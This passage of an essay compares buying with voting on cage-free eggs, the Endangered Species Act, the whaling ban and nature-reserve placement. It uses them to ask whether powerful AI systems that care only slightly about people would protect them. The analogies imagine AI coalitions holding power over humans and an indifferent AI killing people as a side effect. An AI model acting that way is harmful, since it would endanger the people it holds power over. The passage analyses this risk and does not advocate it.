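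Suppose that N other people buy caged eggs. If she buys caged eggs too, she pays p₁ and minds N + 1 boxes. If she buys cage-free, she pays p₂ and minds N boxes. The boxes that other people buy are the same in both cases and drop out of the comparison. She therefore buys cage-free only if:

λ > p₂ − p₁

A ban also makes her pay p₂, but it removes all N + 1 boxes. If she now buys caged eggs, she votes for the ban when λ(N + 1) is greater than the price difference, or:

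λ > (p₂ − p₁) ÷ (N + 1)

People who already buy cage-free gain from the ban without paying more, so they also vote for it. If nobody else buys caged eggs (N = 0), voting for the ban takes as much concern as buying cage-free. If ten other people buy them, voting for the ban takes only an eleventh of that concern.

Take a market of 1,000 people and a price difference of $1. Suppose that 30 per cent have no concern for hens and that the concern of the other 70 per cent is spread evenly between zero and $1.20 a box. The only people who buy cage-free are those whose concern is above $1:

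0.70 × (1.20 − 1.00) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 12 per cent

The other 883 people buy caged eggs. A ban would cost each of them $1 and spare 883 boxes, so a person supports it if she values sparing one box at more than $1 divided by 883, or about a tenth of a cent. Nearly everyone with any concern does, so about 70 per cent vote for the ban. Someone who values sparing a box at ten cents will not pay a dollar to spare one, but she will vote for the ban because sparing 883 boxes is worth about $88 to her.

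People care the same amount when they shop as when they vote, but their purchases show only how many care enough to pay more than a dollar, while their votes show roughly how many care at all. The model predicts that a large electorate will pass a ban whenever more than half of voters have even slight concern.

This result assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of hens, which is hard to believe. Under that assumption, someone in the middle of the range, with 60 cents of concern, would pay about $530 to stop the caged-egg purchases of a single round of shopping. The mall shoppers offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, which suggests that many people do not value animals this way. But the explanation can hold without the assumption. A person who would pay $5 to end cages, regardless of the number of hens, still gets almost nothing for her money by changing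 her own order, while a ban gives her what she wants for a dollar.

### What happened in California

In November 2018, Californians voted on Proposition 12, which among other things banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina and colleagues matched the results in 18,837 voting precincts with supermarket sales from the same year. On average, 62 per cent voted for the measure, while cage-free eggs made up 15 per cent of eggs sold, a gap of 47 percentage points. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen.

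The voters accepted a small cost. Californians each eat about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so switching to cage-free eggs at 2018 prices would have cost each person about $34 a year. A majority voted to impose this cost on everyone, including themselves, although few had chosen to pay it on their own.

The model predicts a wider gap where the price difference is larger, because more expensive cage-free eggs deter shoppers but hardly any voters. It predicts a narrower gap where more people have no concern at all and, more surprisingly, where concern varies more among those who have some. Vukina and colleagues could not observe concern directly, so they used registration with right-leaning parties as a stand-in for having none, and inequality in income and schooling as a stand-in for how much concern varies.

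The price difference had the predicted effect, but a typical variation in it between precincts moved the gap by only about one percentage point. Party registration had a much larger effect. Where the share of right-leaning voters was 19 points higher, a typical variation between precincts, the gap was about 11 points narrower. This fits the model, but almost any theory would predict fewer votes for an animal-welfare law in conservative precincts.

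The results on variety are weaker than the paper claims. Greater income inequality went with a narrower gap on average, as predicted, but with a wider one at the upper end of the range. For schooling, the researchers used an index that rises as people become more alike, so the model predicts that the gap widens as the index rises. The gap narrowed instead, but they counted this as support.

They also acknowledge that a single statewide vote cannot test their central prediction that the gap grows with the number of buyers. The California data confirm that a large gap exists and are compatible with their explanation, but do little to rule out others.

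### Ignorance and expressive voting

A rival explanation is that shoppers wrongly believe the eggs they buy are already cage-free, so a vote for a ban costs them more than they expect. Paul and colleagues found qualified support for this kind of explanation and little for the idea that people vote for a public benefit they cannot buy alone. An earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations it tested. Vukina and colleagues used real votes and purchases but had only indirect evidence of motives, and the snack experiment tested motives directly but in an artificial setting, so neither study settles the question.

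Another rival explanation is expressive voting, which means voting for the satisfaction of taking a stand. Suppose avoiding a ban is worth $34 to a voter, but voting for the hens would give her $1 of satisfaction. She does better to vote for the ban whenever the chance that her vote decides the result is below 1 in 34. In a state with millions of voters, the chance is far lower than that. A majority could then pass a law that most of its members would have rejected if each had been deciding alone. Paul and colleagues found little evidence of expressive voting in their laboratory, but each vote is more likely to decide the result in a small laboratory vote than in a statewide one.

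In some cases, the gap between people's willingness to ban a product and their willingness to avoid it may also be smaller or absent. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish survey in which consumers were no more willing to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves, and another in which the difference for battery cages was not statistically significant. Both surveys used hypothetical choices.

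These explanations have different implications for people who depend on powerful AI systems caring slightly about them. If the gap comes from ignorance, well-informed systems would not have one, and their separate choices would already show what they were willing to give up. If it arises because each actor can achieve little alone, a binding agreement could protect people where separate choices would not. Expressive concern would do little to protect people in a small coalition, because each member would have a real chance of deciding the outcome and would have to make the sacrifices it supported.

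### Four rules compared

The table applies four decision rules to a group of nine. Each member has either a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of choosing a harm, independently of the others. In the row where everyone buys alone, the figure is the average share of the possible harm that occurs. In the other rows, it is the chance that the whole harm occurs.

| Decision rule | Human example | Harm if each member chooses it 30% of the time | Harm if each member chooses it 70% of the time |
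|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can cause the harm | Mouse groups, in which every mouse died | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Each buys alone | California's egg market, with 15% of eggs cage-free | 30% | 70% |
| A majority binds all | Proposition 12, which 62% supported | 10% | 90% |
| Any member can veto the harm | Groups of three that all had to agree to take a donation | Under 0.01% | 4% |

With the same members, the chance of harm can range from almost zero to near certainty, depending on the decision rule. In practice, the rule also affects how people choose (selfish votes rise under a veto, for example), so the real differences may be smaller or larger than these.

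A veto helps the weak only if they are safe when no agreement is reached. If a coalition needed every member's consent to set aside land for people, a single member could block it, leading to the result in the top row. A veto also helps only if the members differ. Nine copies of one AI model might all make the same choice, in which case the top and bottom rows would have the same result.

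## Endangered-species protection: who gets it and when it gives way

Under each of those four rules, the members weigh a harm when it comes up. Legislators can also forbid a harm in advance, so that nobody weighs it again. The United States came close to doing this for extinction in the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act's history tests how long a strict rule lasts when most of its supporters care only slightly.

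### What Congress voted for

The Senate passed its version of the bill by 92 votes to 0. The House approved the final text by 355 to 4, and President Richard Nixon signed it that December.

The Endangered Species Act protects species on an official government list. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do, fund or permit is likely to jeopardise a listed species or damage habitat that officials have designated as critical to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that an agency whose project may affect a listed species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the project would jeopardise the species, the service looks for a safer alternative. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal,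 which the Act defines to include harassing and harming it as well as hunting and trapping it.

Neither section told anyone to compare the value of a species with the cost of saving it. But the votes do not prove that Congress was willing to save species at any cost. Most members probably had eagles and whales in mind, and few can have expected the law to stop a dam. The vote would have been almost unanimous even if nearly all members cared only slightly about endangered species, as long as they expected protection to cost little.

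### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In August 1973, the zoologist David Etnier found an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The fish is about three inches long and lives over clean gravel in moving water. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam, including a law student named Hiram Hill, sued under Section 7.

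In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three to protect the snail darter, a small fish, by halting the Tellico Dam, which was nearly complete and had already cost tens of millions of dollars. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost" and that judges had no authority to strike a different balance.

Congress changed the law within five months, creating the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can permit a project that might wipe out a species. Its members are six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. Under the ordinary procedure, they can permit a project only if they find that it has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation.

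In January 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the White House economist Charles Schultze, observed that the project was 95 per cent complete and that its benefits still did not justify the cost of finishing it. In June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee bypassed the committee with a spending-bill rider that ordered the TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Act. The House accepted the rider in less than a minute, without debate. The Senate rejected it in July but accepted it in September by 48 to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

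The rule gave way even though the committee had estimated that sparing the fish would save money. A few determined backers stood to gain from the dam, and most of the legislators who might have defended the darter did not care enough to fight over one clause in a large bill. A coalition of AI systems that bargained more easily than Congress might protect people in cases like this one, where protection costs less than the harm.

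The darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found more populations elsewhere, and the government took the darter off the list in 2022. In 2025, a team led by Yale biologists concluded that the snail darter is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species.

### From one dam to an entire industry

For 47 years after the Tellico refusal, the committee granted only two exemptions. The table lists its decisions.

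| Year | Project | Main species at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused, then overridden by Congress |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted, with measures to protect the crane's habitat |
| 1992 | 44 federal timber sales in Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales; the government later withdrew its request |
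| 2026 | Oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Granted on grounds of national security |

The first three cases suggest that Congress had written a narrow exemption, but the fourth case was much broader. In January 2025, President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency and told the committee to meet at least four times a year. On 31 March 2026, the committee voted unanimously to exempt the federal offshore oil and gas programme in the Gulf from the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption covers all current leases and any issued through 2029.

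The committee used a clause that nobody had invoked before, under which it "shall" grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds one necessary for national security. The committee's order, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), concludes that the usual tests do not apply in such a case. The Congressional Research Service finds the clause less clear about procedure than the committee does.

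Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the committee that lawsuits under the Act threatened the energy supply the armed forces depend on, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The request came amid what Newsday described as oil shocks and soaring energy prices. But the Act had not stopped any drilling. The government had never denied a Gulf permit because of it, according to *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, a statement by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the exemption. The committee set the rule aside to prevent a possible future disruption to the energy supply.

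The most recent official estimate of the Rice's whale population, from 2022, was 51. In 2025, the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas activity could jeopardise the species' survival unless the industry took precautions, such as measures to prevent ship strikes. Under the order, the "avoidance or minimization measures" described in the earlier opinions must continue. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean measures the drilling agencies had already required before they consulted the wildlife services. On that reading, the extra precautions the fisheries service demanded for the whale could lapse. Three weeks after the vote, according to E&E News' *What God Squad exemption?*, some environmentalists still could not tell which protections remained.

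Courts have not yet decided whether the exemption is lawful. In June, a judge dismissed an older challenge to the fisheries service's opinion because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). District courts dismissed three more suits in November. The last judge to rule held that such cases belong in the appeals courts, where others are pending (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026).

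For people under AI systems, the grounds for the exemption matter more than its size. Any party with a rival can cite security, so competing AI systems could each do so to set aside a rule protecting people. A coalition that held all the power and trusted its own members would have much less use for that justification.

### Harm that nobody intends

The exemption did not change the Act's wording. The government has also narrowed what the Act forbids everywhere else by reinterpreting the word "harm". Logging on private land often involves no federal agency, in which case Section 7 does not apply. Section 9 does, but it protects an animal's habitat only if destroying the habitat counts as harming the animal.

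In 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service decided that the Endangered Species Act's ban on "taking" protected animals could cover damage to their habitat. A revised definition in 1981 covered habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife by disrupting breeding, feeding or shelter. Landowners and timber interests challenged the definition, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three as a reasonable reading of the law. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that "take" covers only acts aimed at particular animals.

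The government proposed dropping the definition in April 2025, received about 358,000 comments and published the final decision in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of "Harm"* (2026) gives the reasons. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The two wildlife services now think Scalia's reading is the best one, partly because other parts of the Act deal with habitat, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land. The Department of the Interior (2026) also promised to reduce burdens on landowners.

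On 14 September, the day the change took effect, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff in a memo how to apply it. Felling a tree with bats in it is now lawful unless the purpose is to kill or catch the bats, according to ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026). The same applies to a ship that accidentally strikes a whale, according to the memo as quoted in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026).

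The legal argument has some force, since three justices accepted it in 1995. But the new reading leaves out most of the danger to animals, because loggers and dam builders usually kill them as a side effect of their work. An AI coalition's promise never to kill people deliberately would have the same gap, because the deaths that Soares expects from an indifferent AI are also side effects.

The change is not settled, since environmental groups and Native American tribes have filed at least four lawsuits against it, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Services rescind ESA harm definition*. Trump's first administration also weakened parts of the Act, which President Joe Biden's administration then restored. The government has proposed four more changes that would make it easier to consider costs when deciding on protection, as National Geographic's *What proposed changes to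 the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) reports. A strict rule that officials must interpret can become much weaker or stronger with each election, even if Congress doesn't change the law.

### Delay, clear-cutting and small budgets

Even before these changes, the Act protected species less strictly than its wording suggests. Section 9 does not protect a species until it is listed, so opponents can gain a great deal by delaying the listing. In *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act* (1999), the economist Amy Ando studied species moving through the stages of listing and found that public opposition could substantially lengthen the wait and public support could shorten it. She used duration analysis, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a wait will end at any given moment.

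Longer delays for species that attract opposition matter because the law says officials should base listing decisions on the biological evidence. Some of the delay could have an innocent cause, since a species whose numbers are in dispute may attract opposition and also take longer to assess. But Emily Puckett and colleagues (2016) examined more than 1,300 listed species and found that even the median wait was about 12 years, although the Act's deadlines imply about two.

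New listings have almost stopped. The Fish and Wildlife Service has listed three species in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. These figures come from the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026), a press release from a group that is suing the agency. According to the release, decisions on nearly 70 other species are overdue, including the alligator snapping turtle, which the agency proposed for protection in November 2021.

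A listing can also be short-lived. The dunes sagebrush lizard lives among the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service first named it a candidate for protection in 1982 and listed it in 2024. In 2026, the agency agreed to end the listing in a settlement with Texas, according to Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*.

Landowners can weaken the rule too, by making sure that it never applies to them. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the American South. A landowner whose pines attract the bird may lose the right to cut them, but she can avoid this by cutting them while they are too young for it. Suppose that waiting would earn her an extra $20,000 if no woodpecker came and cost her $100,000 if one did. With p as the chance that one comes, she does better to cut early when:

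p × $100,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

This is true whenever p is above one in six. She may like woodpeckers and still cut the trees if she would not pay thousands of dollars to have one.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether landowners behave like this, using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut it, and the younger the trees were when cut. The bird had been on the list since 1970, so it was already protected when these owners cut their trees, but it had not yet reached their land.

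Other landowners acted before any restrictions took effect. John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood (2006) studied land near Tucson, Arizona, that officials were considering as critical habitat for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. They estimated that the prospect of restrictions brought development forward by about a year. Both studies show that a penalty for having a rare animal can lead people to get rid of its habitat. But neither measures how much habitat was lost nationwide because of the Act, and both concern species whose homes are easy to identify and remove.

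Since the 1990s, the government has partly remedied this with "safe harbor" agreements, under which landowners who improve habitat face no extra restrictions if more animals move in. A landowner who cares only slightly about the animals can then help them without risking new limits on logging her land.

Funding is the other weak point. Many listed species need more than the Act's ban on harming them. They need people to burn undergrowth, remove predators or breed animals in captivity. Leah Gerber and colleagues (2018) estimated that carrying out the recovery plans for listed species would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and that the government was spending about a quarter of that. Erich Eberhard, David Wilcove and Andrew Dobson (2022) found that funding per listed species had fallen by nearly half since 1985, because the list grew faster than the budget.

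Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina (2007) compared listed species with similar unlisted ones to see whether money made a difference. Listed species with substantial funding tended to improve. Those without it did worse, on average, than the unlisted species. One possible reason is that landowners cleared habitat before restrictions could apply. Matching species cannot rule out that officials listed those already declining faster. Still, the result counts against the idea that a prohibition alone is enough. Similarly, an AI coalition that agreed not to harm people but set aside no resources to feed or shelter them might leave them badly off.

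### Large animals first

The species that get money are often not the ones in most danger. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman tested how well two sets of traits explained American government decisions about vertebrates. One set was scientific, such as how endangered a species was and how few close relatives it had. The other, which they called "visceral", included body size and whether the animal was a mammal or a bird. The visceral traits explained spending better. Larger animals got more, and once the other traits were taken into account, the more endangered species got less.

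Part of this might be sensible, because money may do more good for a species with a few thousand members left than for one that is almost gone, but that would not explain why length should matter.

The bias is at least as strong worldwide. In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (2025), Benoit Guénard of the University of Hong Kong (HKU) and colleagues analysed 14,566 conservation projects spanning 25 years. The projects received about $1.93 billion from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations, according to HKU's *Who gets the lion's share?* (2025). That is about $77 million a year, less than a thousandth of UNEP's figure for domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes. The study covers funding for particular species or groups of species and leaves out most general spending on nature.

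Vertebrates received 82.9 per cent of the conservation funding studied. Plant Based News' *Conservation Funding Prioritizes Large Mammals Over More Threatened Species, Study Finds* reports that birds and mammals got 85 per cent of that share and amphibians 2.8 per cent. Large mammals are a third of threatened mammal species but received 86 per cent of the funding for mammals. Seven sea turtle species received 87 per cent of the funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened. Guénard, quoted in Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, 'Charismatic' Vertebrates*, said that nearly a third of the funding went to unthreatened species, while almost 94 per cent of threatened species got none.

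Some of those neglected species benefit from projects designed for others, as when a frog lives in a reserve created for tigers. But slightly more than half of the money went to projects for a single species, according to HKU's *Most conservation funds go to large vertebrates at expense of neglected species*, so many of those grants offered little to other animals.

Europe has a similar pattern. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* examined 835 projects in the EU's LIFE programme, its main fund for nature. Vertebrates received about €970 million and invertebrates about €150 million. Europe has around 1,800 known species of vertebrates and 130,300 of invertebrates, so the programme spent 468 times as much per vertebrate species as per invertebrate species.

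Public taste probably explains part of this. *Popular interest in vertebrates does not reflect extinction risk* (Davies, Cowley and colleagues, 2018) measured interest through internet searches worldwide and found that it did not follow extinction risk and was associated with bias in conservation investment. The data cannot show whether the interest or the bias came first, since campaigns for pandas also make people search for pandas.

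These figures support the point that Yudkowsky and Soares make with pandas and earwigs. People cannot assume that an AI system would favor them as people favor pandas, because nobody knows which traits would appeal to it. Intelligence and language might appeal to it, or it might prefer something that people would find as odd as a preference for length.

### What the Act has saved

Despite these failures, very few listed species have died out. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for the environmental group NRDC, Bittel (2026) counts 32 extinctions among about 1,700 species listed since 1973, or just under 2 per cent.

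Even this low figure includes species that the Act never had a chance to help. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues found that 71 extinct or possibly extinct species were last seen before they gained protection. Four species were confirmed to have gone extinct after listing and another 22 may have, while 39 listed species had recovered fully.

It is harder to establish how many extinctions the Act has prevented. Greenwald and colleagues put the number at about 291. They estimated how many listed species would have vanished without the Act, using an assumed rate of loss, and subtracted the number that did vanish. The result depends heavily on that rate, which nobody can observe. The team also works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the Act. If the true rate were half what they assumed, the Act would have saved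 roughly 130 species, still far more than the number lost.

Some species owe their recovery to the Endangered Species Act more than others do. The bald eagle recovered largely because the government banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, the year before Congress passed the Act. The California condor is a stronger case for the law, because the decline of a harmful industry would not have saved it without deliberate and expensive work. Only 22 condors were left in 1982. Biologists caught every wild one, bred the birds in captivity and released their descendants, and there are now more than 500.

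The Act has therefore been much better at preventing extinction than at helping species recover. Fewer than one in forty listed species had recovered by 2019, partly because officials often list species when few members remain. If AI systems protected people in the same way, people could reasonably expect some humans to survive, but would have less reason to expect a large population or a quick return to normal life.

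### Did concern save the whales?

The worldwide ban on commercial whaling also seems to have come from concern for other species, and it too was nearly absolute. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which whaling nations had set up after the Second World War to manage the hunt, adopted the ban in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It took effect from the 1985–86 season.

By then, most of the whaling industry had gone. The annual catch fell from more than 60,000 whales in the early 1960s to fewer than 20,000 by 1980. Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling in the early 1960s because it was no longer profitable. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century and reduced Antarctic blue whales from about 239,000 to a few hundred. The IWC fully protected the species only in the 1960s, when hardly any were left to catch. Vegetable oils and petroleum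 products had replaced whale oil in most uses.

The votes changed as the industry shrank. In 1972, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year ban on commercial whaling, but the IWC rejected it. Over the next decade, many countries with no whaling industry joined the commission, some encouraged by campaigners. A ban would cost them nothing. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, which still had whaling fleets, voted against it.

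The decline of whaling alone cannot explain the ban, because some countries wanted to continue, and the United States pressured Japan by threatening its access to American fishing grounds. Scarcity and substitutes for whale products began the industry's decline, and concern for whales seems to have completed it. That concern was strong enough to impose a loss on a few remaining whalers once most countries had nothing to lose, but it had not stopped the hunt while profits were large.

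The ban also had a smaller effect than the recovery of whales might suggest. Humpbacks have returned in large numbers in several oceans, but the IWC had protected them since the 1960s. By 1982, whalers were mainly catching the smaller minke whale. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection to the ban, and Japan left the IWC in 2019 to resume it too. Yet both catch far fewer whales than the fleets of the 1960s did. Norway's whalers often catch well below the country's own quota, which suggests that weak demand now limits the hunt more than the law does.

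If AI systems treated people as humans treated whales, protection would come once protecting people no longer meant giving up anything valuable. Whether it came soon enough would depend on how long that took and how many people were still alive by then. The great whales survived partly because the last few were too scattered to be worth hunting.

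## Nature reserves and habitat loss

The whaling ban passed once whales were worth little to most of the countries voting on it. Land allows a broader test of whether people protect other species mainly when they give up little by doing so, because researchers can estimate how useful almost any square kilometre would be to farmers, loggers or builders. Much of the cost of a reserve is the lost value of these uses, so the location of reserves is evidence of how much people will give up for other species.

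### How much land and sea countries have set aside

In 2022, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 members, set a target of conserving at least 30 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its sea by 2030. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026) reports that, by the official totals, countries had conserved 18.4 per cent of the land and 10.0 per cent of the sea as of June 2026, excluding Antarctica, up from 7.7 and 0.4 per cent in 1990. The totals include national parks and other protected areas, and places that conserve wildlife while serving another purpose, such as military zones and drinking-water catchments.

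Watson (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years*, reviewed the conservation priorities that the United Nations and two conservation organisations set in 1980 and found partial progress at best on most of them. The one clear exception was protected areas, which cover far more than the planners had envisaged.

The 2030 target is still a long way off. Conserved land covers 24.8 million square kilometres, and 30 per cent would be about 40 million. To reach that, governments would have to add more land in four years than the 14.4 million square kilometres they have added since 1990. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2024) reported that 17.6 per cent of land and 8.4 per cent of sea were conserved in October 2024. At the pace since then, the totals would reach about 21 per cent of land and 14 per cent of sea by the end of 2030. Dwyer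 (2026), in *COP17*, reports that the world is a quarter of the way to the target, according to the key indicators in a United Nations review.

The official count of conserved land may be too low. A study published in *Nature* in October 2026 added land that Indigenous communities, private owners and local bodies manage for conservation, and put the total at nearly 27 per cent of the world's land, according to FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026). That would bring the world close to the land target. But counting this land gives wildlife no new protection, because people already managed it for conservation. Even with the extra land, 51 of the 173 ecological regions in the study had less than a tenth of their area protected.

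Only 3.5 per cent of the ocean is effectively protected, according to Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026), so about two thirds of the ocean officially counted as "conserved" lacks effective protection.

Habitat loss has continued throughout. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that over the previous decade people had cleared 10.9 million hectares of forest a year, about the area of Bulgaria. That was down from 17.6 million a year in the 1990s, and new forest offset more than half of the loss. According to the Convention on Wetlands' 2025 outlook, wetlands are shrinking by about half a per cent a year and cover about a fifth less area than in 1970.

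According to the FAO, people cleared about 4.9 million square kilometres of forest between 1990 and 2025, while governments added roughly three times that area to the world's conserved land. Both were possible partly because reserves and farms seldom competed for the same places.

### High, steep and far from roads

Conservationists have long complained that reserves protect "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (*High and Far*, 2009) tested this complaint in all 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of reserves. They divided each country into squares one kilometre wide and modelled how likely each square was to be in a reserve, given its elevation, slope, suitability for farming, distance from roads and cities, and the number of species in its region. If a country had chosen its reserves at random, or to represent all its landscapes, none of these traits would have helped predict which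 squares it protected.

In most countries, several of them did. The table counts the countries where each trait had a statistically significant link with protection.

| Trait | Countries that favoured it | Countries that favoured the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper land | 107 | 25 |
| Higher land | 88 | 52 |
| Far from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Far from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Poor for farming | 76 | 56 |
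| Rich in species | 50 | 80 |

The split on farming could be due to chance, but the other splits are too lopsided for that. The reserves with the strictest rules were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the other reserves.

These counts show only the direction of the bias. To measure its size, Joppa and Pfaff combined the traits to estimate each square's chance of being protected. In the median country, the estimate was three times as high for squares inside reserves as for those outside.

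Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017), in *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, set out three possible motives for choosing a site: to represent every kind of environment, to save places that people prefer for biological, spiritual or other reasons, or to take whatever opportunities come up. A government that protects a mountain because people love mountains would be acting on the second motive, but the researchers concluded that the third drives the global pattern.

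Countries later promised to put reserves in places important for wildlife. *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* (Venter et al., 2018) compared reserves from before 2004 with those that governments created over the next ten years. The newer reserves were no better placed than the old. Both groups missed the places where threatened vertebrates were concentrated and seemed to avoid farmable land. The expansion brought 85 more threatened vertebrate species into the world's reserves. If governments had chosen sites to protect threatened vertebrates, they could have added 3,086 species with the same area of land, or 2,553 at the same cost.

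Unwillingness to pay seems to have been only part of the problem, since governments could have covered 30 times as many species at the same cost. They apparently looked for cheap land without checking which of it had the most species to protect. An AI coalition that cared as little about people as these governments did about other species might plan more carefully, and the same small sacrifice would then do much more good.

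Expert advice has had mixed success in changing where reserves go. Around 2000, conservationists published several maps of priority areas. The Biodiversity Hotspots map marked regions rich in unique plants that had already lost more than 70 per cent of their habitat, while the Last of the Wild map marked the least disturbed places. *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact* (Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) compared the land marked on each map with similar land elsewhere in the same country.

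The hotspot map made no detectable difference. Between 1980 and 2021, the protected share of the hotspot land rose from 5.3 to 12.1 per cent, while that of the comparison land rose from 4.4 to 11.3 per cent. The Last of the Wild map led to an estimated 322,000 square kilometres of additional reserves over 19 years. Tjaden-McClement and colleagues suggest that governments followed the advice that matched the remote, inexpensive land they already preferred to protect. However, the researchers found comparable land for only 14 per cent of the hotspot land, and the map may have had more influence elsewhere.

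More precise advice may work better. *Key Biodiversity Areas and Important Plant Areas*, by Langley, Starnes and colleagues, examines individual sites in 28 countries that experts had identified as important for wildlife or plants. Between 2010 and 2024, land inside these sites was 4.4 times as likely to gain protection as land outside. Governments might have chosen many of these sites without the experts, so the figure does not prove that the advice worked, but it is good evidence that governments consider more than cost.

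### What would have happened anyway

A forest on a remote mountainside may stand for centuries because nobody wants to clear it. If a government declares it a reserve, people credit the law, even though the forest would have survived without it. A reserve's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened there and what would have happened without the reserve. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it by matching. They pair each protected square of land with an unprotected one of similar elevation, slope, soil and distance from roads, and compare how much people cleared on each.

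Suppose that over 20 years, people clear 5 per cent of the land inside a country's reserves and 20 per cent of the land outside them. A simple comparison credits the reserves with preventing the difference:

20 − 5 = 15 percentage points

But suppose that all the reserves are on remote land. A quarter of the unprotected land is equally remote, and people clear 8 per cent of that, compared with 24 per cent of the accessible land that makes up the rest. (The average is still 20 per cent.) The fair comparison is with the remote land only:

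8 − 5 = 3 percentage points

Location accounted for four fifths of the apparent effect. The reserves still prevented three eighths of the clearing that would have happened on their land. If the government had put them on accessible land and they had prevented the same fraction of clearing, clearing there would have fallen from 24 to 15 per cent, and each square kilometre of reserve would have saved three times as much habitat.

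Matching cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how well local people are organised against loggers. It can also overstate a reserve's effect if loggers who are kept out move to the nearby comparison land.

*Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* summarises a later study in which Joppa and Pfaff applied matching to 147 countries. Matching reduced the apparent effect of protection in 80 per cent of the countries, but protection had still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75 per cent of them.

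Broader studies of conservation also find benefits. Anthony Waldron and colleagues (2017) estimated that conservation spending in 109 countries reduced the decline of birds and mammals between 1996 and 2008 by a median of 29 per cent per country. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how much worse the losses would have been without the money. Penny Langhammer and colleagues (2024) combined 186 studies that compared outcomes with and without a conservation measure, such as a reserve or the removal of an invasive predator. In about two thirds of 665 trials, the measure improved the state of wildlife or slowed its decline. The true success rate may be lower, because researchers are more likely to study well-run projects and to publish good results.

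Simple correlations are less convincing. *Expanding protected area coverage for migratory birds could improve long-term population trends* examined 30 species that migrate between Europe and Africa, and found better long-term population trends among those that spent more of their time in Europe's protected areas. But farmland birds spent less time in protected areas than other species did, and modern farming has harmed them in many ways, so farming may explain the difference in trends as much as reserves do.

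### When the land becomes valuable

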